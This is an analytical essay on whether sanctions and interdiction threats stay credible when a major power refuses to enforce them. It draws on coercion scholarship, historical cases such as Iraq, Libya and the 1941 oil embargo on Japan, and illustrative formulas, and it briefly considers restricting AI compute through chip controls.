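# Do threats of sanctions and interdiction stay credible when a major power will not enforce them?

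## What a coercive threat is and how support for it can be withheld

In the UN Security Council, the United States, Britain and France hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, while Russia and China deny it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (March 2026).

A coercive threat couples a demand with a penalty for ignoring it. Governments often threaten sanctions, which are restrictions on trade, finance or travel, in this way. The sender is the state or group of states that makes the threat, and the target is the state whose behaviour the sender wants to change or prevent. A sender that wants to cut a target off from oil, arms or bank credit can give orders only to its own companies and navy, so it depends on other governments for the rest. A refusing power is a major power that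 says publicly that it will not help.

Credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the sender is to carry out the threat if the target does not comply. It is separate from how much the penalty would hurt. A target may be certain that an embargo is coming but not fear it, because a neighbour will sell it everything the embargo cuts off. Or it may fear a naval blockade but doubt that anyone will dare to mount one. A major power's refusal to enforce the threat can produce either situation.

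### Deterrence and compellence

A sender deters when it threatens a target to keep it from starting something, and compels when it threatens a target to make it stop or undo something. The distinction comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), sorted threats by who has to make the first move. He gave the example of two cars. Once a driver has parked across the road, he has nothing more to do, and the other driver decides whether they crash. To make the parked driver clear the road, the other driver has to go so fast that he can no longer brake in time, while still leaving the parked driver time to move.

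Deterrent and compellent threats also differ in timing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because it is carried out only if and when the target crosses the line. A compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the threat. Schelling adds that the sender often has to start a compellent penalty before the target believes in it and continue until the target gives way, so the sender must be able to bear it for that long.

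If a deterrent threat of sanctions works, nobody has to enforce it, so a major power that refuses to take part can weaken it only by changing what the target expects. But an embargo meant to reverse something already done needs customs officers, banks and perhaps ships to enforce it month after month, and other states can stop enforcing it at any point.

The line between deterrence and compellence is sometimes blurred. Stopping an overflight or occupation already under way might look like deterring its continuation. Schelling puts such cases nearer to compellence, because the target has to change what it is doing and the sender may have to start hurting the target before it does.

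Every coercive threat also needs an assurance, which is the promise, spoken or implied, that a target which complies will escape the penalty. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will save him. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, treats the assurance as being as important as the threat, because the victim has to see the pain as depending on his own conduct. Each quiet day confirms a deterrent assurance. Compellent assurances are harder to believe, because a state that pulls back a mile under pressure can hardly know whether the sender will demand a second mile. When several states have imposed a penalty together, the target needs to believe that all of them will lift it, so a larger coalition can make the threat more severe but the assurance less believable.

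### What helps a threat to succeed

George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), compared seven American attempts at coercion, from the oil embargo on Japan in 1941 to the ultimatum to Iraq in 1990–91. Coercive diplomacy is Alexander George's name for using threats, often along with persuasion and concessions, to make an opponent stop or reverse what it has begun. He avoided the word compellence, partly because it also covers blackmail. The book ends with eight conditions that favour success:

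- a clear objective
- strong motivation on the sender's side
- an asymmetry of motivation, meaning that the target believes the sender cares more about the outcome than the target does
- a sense of urgency in the target
- strong leadership
- adequate domestic and international support
- the target's fear of an escalation it could not accept
- clear terms for settling the crisis

George and Simons do not claim that any of these is enough by itself, and they call very few of them necessary. They give most weight to four: asymmetry of motivation, urgency, fear of escalation, and clear terms. Only the two clear successes, the Laos crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had all four, and no other case clearly had more than one.

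International support is on the list, but only as half of one condition, and that condition is not among the leading four. George and Simons call it important in some cases, and the Libyan case shows why they qualify the claim. In early 1986 Ronald Reagan could not get his European allies to join in economic sanctions against Muammar Qaddafi's government, which he wanted to punish for supporting terrorism. Their reluctance weakened the threat of sanctions and was one of the reasons he turned to military pressure by the United States alone. After American air strikes that April, several of the same allies adopted the kinds of sanctions they had earlier declined.

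But the low ranking probably understates what a refusing power can do, because an outside power can also affect the conditions that George and Simons rank highest. By their account, China strongly encouraged North Vietnam in 1965 to resist any bargain that compromised its national goals, which strengthened its motivation. They also suggest that Lyndon Johnson may have avoided giving Hanoi an ultimatum because he would not have wanted to back it with all-out air attacks that risked Chinese and Soviet intervention. If so, the risk of intervention by third parties reduced both the urgency of the threat and the fear of escalation. Seven cases with a single sender and two clear successes are also thin evidence for any ranking.

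Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005/06) offers a later, shorter scheme that makes the role of outside support easier to see. It judges the strategy of the sender, the United States, towards Libya from 1981 to 2003 by three criteria. Proportionality means that the sender's tools are adequate to its demand, which is easier to achieve when it demands a new policy than when it demands a new government. Reciprocity means that both sides understand which concession earns which reward, and that the target does not expect the reward without making the concession. Coercive credibility means that the sender has convinced the target that refusing to cooperate will have consequences.

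Jentleson and Whytock write that all three are easier to achieve when other major international actors are supportive and opposition at home is limited. A major power's refusal to enforce the threat could damage each of them. It takes tools away from the sender, so a demand that was proportionate to the sender's means becomes too large for them. If the refusing power offers trade or aid, the target can get the reward without making the concession. The refusal also gives the target another reason to doubt that defiance will have consequences. In the Libyan case, the outside actors included Western Europe, which mattered partly because it could have replaced American trade.

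Libya's record partly fits this. Jentleson and Whytock count the American sanctions and air strikes of 1981–88 as a failure, the more multilateral sanctions of 1989–98 as a mixed result, and the direct talks of 1999–2003, which ended with Libya giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, as a success. But other things changed over those years besides the degree of support. Reagan's officials had privately wanted Qaddafi gone, an aim out of proportion to their means, and Libya's domestic politics and economy also affected its vulnerability. Crystal reviews the same history in *Coercive Diplomacy* and names strong multilateral support as one of five components of success. One country's history cannot show how much that component contributed compared with the other four.

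Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, counted 210 episodes in which a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened military force if the target did not comply. Targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Smaller collections with different rules give lower figures. Jentleson and Whytock, for example, cite a 32% success rate across two sets of American case studies. Threats often fail by any of these counts, so the failure of a threat that a major power opposed does not by itself prove that the opposition caused it.

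In Sechser's comparisons, threats that came with a visible show of force, such as a mobilisation, succeeded half the time, while threats without one succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Yet senders that outspent their targets on arms succeeded less often (36.2%) than senders that did not (59.6%). These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between cases, and strong states may pick harder disputes. Still, they offer little evidence that a sender can make up for missing partners with military strength.

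Sechser excluded threats of sanctions alone, so his 41.4% figure does not estimate how often sanctions work. Although 24 of the episodes had more than one challenger, he counted a state as a challenger only if it threatened to take part in the use of force, which excludes governments that only gave their vote, closed their ports or cut off trade.

### Ways of withholding support

A refusing power can do several things, listed here roughly from the least to the greatest commitment on its part.

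1. Abstain. An abstention adds no weight to a measure and does not stop it. Pakistan and Somalia abstained in March 2026 when the Security Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about the Iran sanctions at all, and the meeting went ahead by eleven votes to two.

2. Veto. A permanent member of the Council can block a new measure this way, but it cannot repeal an old one. When Russia and China vetoed another year of expert monitoring for Iran in September 2026, Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions themselves still bound every UN member, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports.

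3. Declare the measure void, as Russia and China have done with the restored sanctions on Iran. This goes further than a veto because it concerns a measure that other states regard as law already. It gives any government that would like to ignore the measure a legal argument for doing so.

4. Decline to apply the measure at home. The refusing power's companies, banks and ports carry on as before, as those of the European allies did when Reagan asked for sanctions on Libya.

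5. Block monitoring. A state can reject proposed investigators or prevent a sanctions committee from getting a chair. The prohibition stays on paper, and the sender has less impartial evidence of who is breaking it.

6. Supply the target. Here the government sets out to replace what the sanctions cut off, where under the fourth item it merely let its traders alone.

7. Protect the target militarily, with a guarantee, an escort for its ships, or troops on its soil. A sender that stops a cargo now risks a fight with a major power.

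8. Threaten the enforcers. The refusing power becomes a sender itself. During the Suez crisis of 1956 the Soviet Union demanded that Britain and France end their military operations at the canal and threatened them with force. Sechser codes the threat to France as one of only six successes by a nuclear-armed state against a target without nuclear weapons.

These acts weaken a threat in different ways. Abstentions, vetoes and declarations of invalidity affect its legal authority. They don't move any cargo themselves, but a government or bank that was already reluctant to comply may take them as permission not to. Blocked monitoring leaves the sender with too little information. When the refusing power keeps its own market open to the target, or supplies it, the penalty does less harm even if the sender imposes it in full. Military protection and threats against the enforcers make it riskier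 for the sender to act. This reduces credibility in the strict sense, because the target has more reason to think that the sender will back down.

The order of the list therefore does not indicate the damage, which depends on what the threat needs in order to work. Schelling describes a case from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and the army had no other source. A second supplier would have ended the threat at once, but a hostile council vote would have changed nothing. The vote mattered much more in the 1990 crisis over Kuwait. George and Simons stress that the United States could go to the Security Council without fear of a Soviet veto, and then used the Council's authority to draw other countries into the sanctions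 and later into the military force.

A state can also take one of these steps without the others. It may vote against sanctions and then apply them because its banks do not want trouble, or vote for them and let its traders take over the business that others give up. The last two steps are themselves promises or threats, so the target also has to judge whether they are credible. In September 1962 the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would begin the unleashing of war. Six weeks later, when the US Navy quarantined the island, Moscow protested against piracy and, as Schelling reads the statement, chose words that loosened its commitment to Cuba.

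### Compute as something a sender could restrict

Some proposals would apply the same instruments to artificial intelligence by targeting compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second in practice, a single chip would need about 8,000 years to finish. Finishing in a hundred days would take about 29,000 chips working together, plus the electricity and cooling to run them. Few companies can make such chips, and a site that holds tens of thousands of them is hard to hide, so a government could conceivably limit large runs by controlling who gets the chips. A threat against runs that nobody has begun would be deterrence. A demand that a state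 halt a run under way, or give up chips it has already installed, would be compellence, and would need a deadline and enforcers willing to keep up the pressure until the state complied.

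## How a refusal changes the target's decision

A threat works when the target would rather comply than defy it and take the consequences. A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how a major power's refusal changes that choice.

### The condition for compliance

The target gains B from defying the demand, which might be the value of a weapons programme or of a strip of occupied land. Under full enforcement of the threatened sanctions, the target would lose K, measured in the same units. If some states keep trading with the target, it avoids a share L of that loss, called the leakage, and loses only (1 − L)K.

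The target does not know what the sender will do. It thinks that the sender will carry out the threat with probability p if it defies. It also sees some probability, r, that the sender will punish it even if it complies. Defying is then worth B − p(1 − L)K on average, and complying is worth −r(1 − L)K. The target complies when complying is worth at least as much as defying, which works out to:

B ≤ (p − r)(1 − L)K

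The right-hand side is the largest gain the threat can outweigh. Here p is the credibility of the threat, and a low r means the target believes the assurance.

Suppose K = 100, B = 40 and r = 0.1, and a major power announces that it will not take part. The table shows what happens if the refusal lowers p, raises L, or both.

| | p | L | Largest gain the threat can outweigh | Target with B = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
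| Before the refusal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 63 | complies |
| Only p falls | 0.6 | 0.1 | 45 | complies |
| Only L rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 35 | defies |
| Both change | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25 | defies |

With these numbers, the threat survives the fall in p but not the rise in L, though other numbers would reverse the result. The damage from a refusal depends on the refusing power's role. If it had promised warships or diplomatic cover, its refusal mostly lowers p. If it was a large trading partner of the target and the sender was counting on it to close its market, its refusal raises L. If it traded little with the target and had no part in enforcement, p and L may barely change.

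The effect also depends on how much the target values what it would gain. With these numbers, the refusal changes the behaviour only of targets whose gain (B) lies between 25 and 63. A target with B = 20 complies with or without the refusal, and one with B = 70 would defy even a united coalition.

A sender can make up for some leakage by making punishment more likely. If half the cost leaks away, p must be at least 0.9 for the target in the example to comply. Once leakage passes about 56%, even certain punishment won't make the target comply. Trade statistics would be needed to determine whether real embargoes leak that much.

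### The sender's own costs

The value of p depends on a decision the sender has yet to make, although the table simply lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6. If the target defies the threat, the sender has to decide whether punishing it is worth lost sales for the sender's exporters, patrols by its navy, and a possible quarrel with the refusing power.

Suppose carrying out the threat is worth 80 to the sender, mostly because it wants other states to believe its next threat. The target thinks the sender's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The sender punishes if its cost is below 80, so the target puts the probability of punishment, p, at 0.8. If the major power's refusal adds 20 to the cost, p drops to 0.6. It also drops to 0.6 if the refusal leaves the cost unchanged but reduces the worth of punishing from 80 to 60, as it might when the embargo leaks and the sender gets less out of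 it.

When a big trading partner refuses, the penalty hurts less, and the sender has less reason to impose it. L and p will therefore often change together, and the row of the table in which only L rises probably makes the sender's position look stronger than it is. The refusal may also change how determined the target thinks the sender is.

### Smaller demands

The sender can also demand less, which gives the target less to gain from defiance. After the refusal in the example, the sender could look for a demand with B = 25, perhaps a cap on the weapons programme instead of its closure. The target would then comply.

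In the 2018 book chapter *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models how a sender would make this choice when the penalty is war. He adapts the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other can only accept or reject. In his version, the target already owns the disputed item, which is worth 1, and the sender demands a share x. If the target gives in, the sender gets x and the target keeps 1 − x. If the target refuses, they fight, and the winner takes the whole item. Both sides, including the winner, also suffer losses from fighting.

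Let w be the sender's chance of winning a war and c the target's cost of fighting it. The target expects 1 − w − c from a war, so it will accept any demand up to w + c. If the sender knows both numbers, it demands w + c and its threat always succeeds. A stronger sender demands more but is no more likely to succeed.

Threats can fail once the sender is unsure how much a war would cost the target. Sechser supposes that the target is either tough, with a low cost of fighting, or weak, with a high one. As an example (the numbers aren't Sechser's), let w = 0.4, and let fighting cost a tough target 0.1, a weak target 0.3 and the sender 0.2. Both kinds of target would accept a demand of 0.5, but only a weak one would accept 0.7. If the sender thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is tough, demanding 0.7 brings it 0.55 on average, which is better than the certain 0.5 from the smaller demand.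 If it thinks the chance is 50%, demanding 0.7 brings only 0.45 on average, so it demands 0.5 instead. The two demands are worth the same to the sender at 40%. In general, this break-even chance is the weak target's cost minus the tough target's, divided by the sum of the sender's cost and the weak target's.

This leads to two results that most people would not expect:

- Threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because the sender asks less of them.
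- Stronger senders fail more often. Power makes fighting cheaper for the sender and widens the gap between what a war costs a weak target and what it costs a tough one, so the sender gambles on the large demand more readily. If the sender's cost in the example halves and both target costs grow by half, the break-even chance rises from 40% to about 55%.

Stronger senders still do better on average in the model because they gain more when their larger demands succeed. In Sechser's earlier count of military threats, senders that outspent their targets on arms did worse, which fits the argument but could have other explanations.

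He then adds a possible second dispute. This gives a weak target a reason to refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted, because fighting once can make it look tough and lead to a smaller demand next time. If both sides value the second dispute half as much as the first, the most the weak target in the example will concede falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

If a refusal weakens the sender, Sechser's logic suggests that the sender will ask for less, and its threats may then succeed about as often as before. The refusal would still reduce how much the target gives up, but a count of successes and failures would not show this. Applying the model here is a stretch, because it includes neither third parties nor sanctions, and Sechser names both as gaps. Some demands also cannot be reduced, such as a demand that a ruler resign, and a sender that has already announced its demand publicly may find it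 embarrassing to ask for less.

Senders don't always moderate their demands enough, even when they have good reason to. In 1939 Joseph Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border from Finland. He also wanted to avoid a war, which might have brought in Britain, France or the United States. He softened his terms several times but turned down Finnish counteroffers, and in November he attacked. Sechser puts the Soviet dead at perhaps 127,000.

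### Whether the target believes the promise

In the example, r, the target's estimate of the chance that it will be punished even if it complies, stayed at 0.1. If r is 0.4 instead, and no major power has refused to enforce the threat, the threat can outweigh a gain of at most 36, so the target defies even a united coalition.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), explain why this problem is worst for powerful senders. A state that would probably win a war risks little by threatening one, so the target believes the threat. But the same state also risks little by making a new demand after the target has complied, so the target doubts its promise. In the formula, power raises both p and r, and could either widen or narrow the gap between them. Cebul and colleagues think a powerful sender can keep r down by earning a reputation for leaving states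 alone after they comply.

Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about a hypothetical crisis set in 2025. In it, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, and threatens to put pressure on American forces nearby. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region. They also varied whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

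On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by 0.40 points and lowered their belief in the assurance by 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by 0.34, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Military superiority also reduced resistance, so on balance it helped the sender in this case.

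Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power helped because the typical respondent was unsure whether China would follow through, which left a lot of room for p to rise. If a target already puts p at 0.95, more power can add at most 0.05 to p but could add much more to r. The arithmetic seems right, but the experiment did not test this claim. The respondents also were not leaders with a country to lose, although Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to react in the same direction.

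Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the broader problem the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a sender takes to make its threat more believable tend to weaken its promise not to punish a target that complies. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on the subject, gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The sender may have attached several demands to one penalty. Another state with demands of its own may go on punishing. Or the concession may reveal something that leads the sender to ask for more.

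South Africa's government saw little point in conceding on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, because it expected the sanctions to continue over apartheid. Saddam Hussein came to a similar view in the 1990s, telling his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or without them.

The American oil embargo of 1941 is perhaps the clearest case. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, so leakage could not have been the main problem. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, Franklin Roosevelt answered Japanese concessions in September with two new conditions and made ten further demands in late November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did. In the formula's terms, p and r were both close to 1, and the severity of an embargo makes almost no difference when the gap between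 them is close to zero. Pauly admits that no theory of coercion can explain the Pacific War by itself, and other readings of Japan's decision are possible.

A promise to lift sanctions may be less credible than a promise not to use force. Pauly points out that sanctions are usually already in place during negotiations, so the sender has to act to keep its word, while a sender that has threatened to bomb only has to hold back. Targets have some reason to doubt that the United States will lift sanctions, because between 2009 and 2019 the US Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed.

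### Could a refusing power make the promise more believable?

If the target mainly worries about what the sender will do after the target complies, an outside power that can restrain the sender might help. Pauly suggests that one great power may check another's ability to prey on weaker states, so the assurance dilemma may be worse when there is only one great power. He offers this as a subject for research and does not test it.

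Under the formula, a major power's refusal to join sanctions could make a threat succeed where a united coalition's threat failed. Suppose a major power declines to join the sanctions against the target that put r at 0.4 and defied a united coalition, but makes clear that it will oppose any further penalty once the target has complied. If r falls to 0.1, while p slips only to 0.7 and leakage rises only to 0.2, the threat can outweigh a gain of 48, and the target complies.

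But the refusing power has to make its protection conditional on the target complying. If it protects the target whatever the target does, p falls along with r and the sender gains little or nothing. Most refusing powers don't want the target to give in, so they have no obvious reason to attach that condition. Cebul and colleagues mention in a note some evidence that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the United States. If so, this seems to have made him fear the threat less, which lowers p. It did not make him trust American promises, and he and his cabinet still believed that Washington wanted to remove them.

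Even if a refusal makes the coalition smaller, it probably doesn't make the coalition's promise much easier to keep. In Pauly's account, the partners that spoil a bargain are those that want more from the target than the sender does and can punish it on their own. A power that declines to punish the target at all isn't one of them, so its departure does little to reduce the risk that a partner will spoil the bargain.

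An outside power also has limited ability to restrain the sender. Russia and China were parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which the United States waived sanctions. Washington reimposed them in 2018, and because they were American sanctions, it did not need Russian or Chinese consent. A refusing power could probably make an assurance more believable in a few cases, where the sender depends on that power and the power wants the target to comply. Nothing in Pauly's cases or in the survey experiment shows that this has happened.

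### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for time. Sanctions do their damage over months or years, and the target may expect to outlast them. If the cost of 100 builds up evenly over ten months but the target thinks the enforcers will give up after five, the original threat can outweigh a gain of only 31.5, and the target defies it. A power that refuses to enforce the sanctions can help the target hold out longer, for instance with a loan.

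It also treats each state as one person, but the people who suffer from sanctions may have no say in the decision. When they do, sanctions can work quickly. An American tariff law of 1890 set off a depression in Hawaii, and many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation by the United States came to support it. Domestic politics matters for the sender too. Ronald Reagan's administration tried to separate its nuclear demands on South Africa from the dispute over apartheid, until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid.

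The target may also defy the threat by mistake, because it acts on its own estimates of p, r and L, which may be wrong. Suppose it hears the refusal, expects leakage to halve the cost, and defies. If the refusing power then sends almost nothing and leakage stays at 0.1, the target faces an expected cost of 72 for a gain of 40. A refusal can therefore make a threat fail even if the refusing power provides no trade or aid.

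The formula's largest omission is probably the difference between punishing an act and preventing it. The formula assumes that a target that defies the threat always gets B, but a sender that can seize the cargo or withhold a vital part may stop the act. If it succeeds with probability q, defying brings the target only (1 − q)B on average. In the example, the threat can still outweigh a gain of 25 after a full refusal. A sender that can stop the act three times in eight lowers the target's expected gain from 40 to 25, so the target complies again. If prevention is certain, the target's opinion of the threat hardly matters. For example, a government that cannot get enough chips cannot start a large AI training run, whatever it thinks of the penalty.

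## What a public refusal tells the target and the other enforcers

A government that dislikes an embargo can quietly stop inspecting cargo. Prohibited goods then get through, but the target and the other enforcers may need months to find out how much. If the government announces its refusal, they adjust before any cargo has moved. The target starts looking for a supplier, and each of the other enforcers expects a heavier burden and knows that the rest expect it too. The announcement also makes the refusal harder to reverse, because the government would have to back down publicly.

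It is harder to say what these audiences should conclude about the sender, because the major power may have refused for different reasons. It may have found out that the sender wants more than it admits, it may think the sender is bluffing, or it may just have a contract to protect.

### What approval tells other governments

Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), asks why a state strong enough to act alone would take its plans to an international organisation (an IO), where other states can delay or block them. His answer depends on what foreign leaders and their publics know. He assumes that the leaders can judge a war's effects for themselves but are unsure what the state threatening it ultimately wants. The publics know little about either, and since one citizen has almost no influence on foreign policy, few people study the matter and most look for a shortcut.

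The UN Security Council helps with both problems. A sender that goes there gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain, loses time, and exposes its conduct to scrutiny. A state with far-reaching ambitions would be less willing to accept these limits, so other leaders can infer that the sender's aims are limited. The Council's vote gives publics a second opinion from members with very different interests, since a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto. Thompson takes this argument about publics from research on the US Congress, where a committee whose members disagree gives the full chamber more reliable information than a committee of enthusiasts. Outsiders learn little from a "coalition of the willing" because its members already agreed with the sender.

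Thompson wrote about military intervention, though he thinks the argument also covers economic coercion in principle. In his account, the vote mainly informs third parties, and the target learns from it only indirectly. The target can count the sender's supporters, and it may find the sender's assurance easier to believe if the sender has publicly accepted limits on its aims, which would lower r in the compliance formula.

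The same reasoning suggests that a refusal is more informative when it comes from a friend. Suppose a foreign public thinks it equally likely that the sender's aims are limited or far-reaching. A close ally would support the sender 95% of the time if the aims are limited and 85% of the time if they aren't. A habitual opponent would support it 20% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. These made-up numbers lead to the following estimates that the aims are limited:

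| | After it supports the sender | After it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close ally | 53% | 25% |
| Habitual opponent | 91% | 45% |

The opponent's refusal hardly changes the estimate of 50%, because everyone expected it, but the ally's refusal halves the estimate. When a major power objects to most of the sender's threats, one more objection therefore does little damage to a threat's credibility, although the major power can still do a lot of damage by trading with the target.

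The same signals affect the crisis itself. Chapman and Wolford (2010) argue in *International Organizations, Strategy, and Crisis Bargaining* that an organisation can raise or lower the cost of a leader's policy by opposing or supporting it.

### Bargaining with a sender that could act alone

Erik Voeten, in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), treats the Council as a place where states bargain in the knowledge that the strongest of them could act without it. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 100 (everything the sender wants), suppose that the refusing power prefers 0. By acting alone the sender would get 100 but pay a cost of 40, so acting alone is worth 60 to it. The sender will accept any resolution that authorises 60 or more. The refusing power would rather have 60 than watch the sender take 100, so the two can agree somewhere in between. If acting alone would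 cost the sender 100 or more, the refusing power can veto the resolution and get the 0 it wants. (The numbers aren't Voeten's.)

A veto might therefore mean that the sender has no good way to act alone. But the refusing power may also have misjudged how hard it would be for the sender to act alone and demanded too many concessions, or it may prefer that the sender act without authorisation so that it can denounce the action. The target cannot tell from the vote which explanation is right, so if it assumes after every veto that the threat has passed, it will sometimes be wrong.

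Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied Voeten's argument to Syria. Russia had shielded Bashar al-Assad's government in the Council, but after Barack Obama threatened air strikes over chemical weapons, Russia agreed with the United States to bring the Council a plan for dismantling Assad's chemical arsenal. Obama had asked Congress to approve the strikes and might well have lost the vote, so even a doubtful threat to act alone may have been enough to make Russia bargain.

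The argument probably works less well for sanctions, because a sender can rarely enforce them alone. If the sender needs the refusing power's own customs officers, it has no alternative to use as leverage in bargaining.

### Partners that dilute a threat

Keeping a reluctant partner can also make a threat less convincing. Wolford (2014), in *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, models a coalition leader that must take an expensive step, such as mobilising an army, to convince the target it will fight. Its partner will stay only if the war looks likely to be cheap. To keep the partner, the leader may prepare a bombing campaign when only preparing an invasion would convince the target. In his own summary of the article, *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*, Wolford says this tends to happen against weaker opponents, who don't believe the diluted threat and end up in a war that the leader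 could have avoided by acting without the partner. Against strong opponents, the partner makes war less likely because the leader is less tempted to bluff.

In Wolford's model, a partner's refusal could even make a threat more believable, because a leader can prove its resolve by going ahead without the coalition's support. But this works only if the leader does go ahead, and one that softens its threat after losing a partner shows that it lacks resolve.

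*War and diplomacy on the world stage* extends the analysis to third parties that may oppose the sender diplomatically. If their opposition would raise the cost of war only modestly, the prospect discourages the sender from bluffing. If it would raise the cost a lot, the sender may hide how willing it is to fight to keep their support. The target then underestimates that willingness and takes a risk it would otherwise have avoided. So the sender's fear that a major power will refuse its support can mislead the target even if the major power never refuses.

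It is less clear how serious these problems are in practice. In his master's thesis, *Playing Poker with a Committee*, Burgess (2007) compares coalition threats to a poker game in which a committee must approve every bet and some members would rather not play. He examined three Western attempts to coerce the Serbs in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995, and the attempt to get Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990. He judged them against Peter Viggo Jakobsen's ideal policy, which consists of a threat to defeat the opponent quickly and cheaply, a deadline, an assurance against further demands, and an offer of inducements.

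Coalition members almost always quarrelled over force, contributions and ultimatums, as expected. Burgess nevertheless concludes that the coalitions made threats close to the ideal, because pressure to act grew over time and a powerful member eventually took the lead, persuading the others and carrying much of the burden. This should reassure a sender whose partners are only hesitant, but it is less reassuring when a power has already refused in public. The pressure can also build slowly, and in Bosnia it took three years.

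### Does the sender's record matter?

If a refusal makes the sender abandon its threat, the next target may remember. Political scientists disagree about how much that matters.

Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argues that leaders under threat give the past little weight. They ask whether the country threatening them has the power to carry out the threat without too much harm to itself, and whether it has enough at stake to want to. He studied German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and British and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously, which Press attributes to growing Soviet military power.

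Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, argues the opposite for sanctions. A target cannot see how much pain the sender will accept, so it looks at how consistently the sender has carried out earlier threats against states that resisted. Her main example of a damaging record is the American dispute with China over human rights. After 1989 the United States repeatedly threatened to end China's normal trading status. American business lobbied against doing so, and one trade group estimated that 100,000 American jobs were at risk. China didn't give way, and in 1994 Bill Clinton announced he would renew the status without conditions. Kleinberg tested the argument on a large collection of sanctions threats, using the sender's record overall, against the same target, and in the same kind of dispute. Based on her results, she advises senders to mind their reputations.

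The two could each be right about their own subject. Press studied a few crises in which leaders feared a major war and had intelligence services working on little else. Sanctions threats are far more common and usually matter less, so a target may have a long record of past threats to consult and no better information.

Press and Kleinberg differ over how much damage one refusal does. If Press is right, the damage depends on what the refusing power would have contributed. Losing a large trading partner could ruin the present threat, but the next threat would be judged separately. On Kleinberg's account, the refusal alone doesn't harm the sender's record, which depends on the sender's own actions. The record suffers if the sender then backs down, and that harm carries over into later disputes. This reputation view predicts longer-lasting damage, but it also gives the sender a reason to impose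 sanctions it expects to leak.

### Iraq with and without the Council

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Security Council imposed a trade embargo. American and British warships could have enforced it straight away. Margaret Thatcher wanted to stop the ships that were still supplying Iraq, but Secretary of State James Baker persuaded George H. W. Bush to wait, because acting alone might lose Soviet support. The Council authorised enforcement on 25 August, after China, France and the Soviet Union had rejected the loose American wording, "minimum use of force", in favour of measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances".

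The same thing happened with the war itself. Thompson recounts that by November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain would support an attack only if the Council approved it. On 29 November the Council authorised "all necessary means". Moscow had wanted to give Iraq until the end of January, but France brokered a deadline of 15 January. Almost forty countries contributed personnel, and foreign governments gave the United States $54 billion.

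There seems to be good evidence that approval brought in supporters, though these governments may have been willing to help anyway, in which case the vote only recorded their support. Thompson replies that most of them were torn. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia, who had the most to fear from Iraq, at first resisted American help, and Mikhail Gorbachev insisted until the end of October that force was unacceptable. Egypt and Turkey pressed Baker for resolutions that would protect them from opposition at home.

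The threat had about as much support as a sender could hope for, but it did not get Iraq out of Kuwait, and the coalition had to fight. According to an Iraqi transcript, Saddam Hussein had told the American ambassador in July 1990 that her society could not accept ten thousand dead in one battle. If he believed that, he doubted America's willingness to take casualties, and no UN vote would have changed his mind.

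In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned it of serious consequences. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a further resolution declaring that Iraq had missed that opportunity. On 10 March 2003 France announced that it would vote against such a resolution. Russia also opposed it, and a week later the sponsors gave up without a vote. That evening George W. Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, and the invasion followed.

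The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (Woods et al., 2006), which drew on interviews with captured Iraqi officials and on captured documents, concluded that Saddam had counted on France and Russia to prevent an invasion and expected any attack to stop short of Baghdad. The prisoners had reasons to blame their former ruler, but the account agrees with other evidence that he thought outside powers would restrain Washington. If it is right, the refusals lowered his estimate of p when the true probability was very high.

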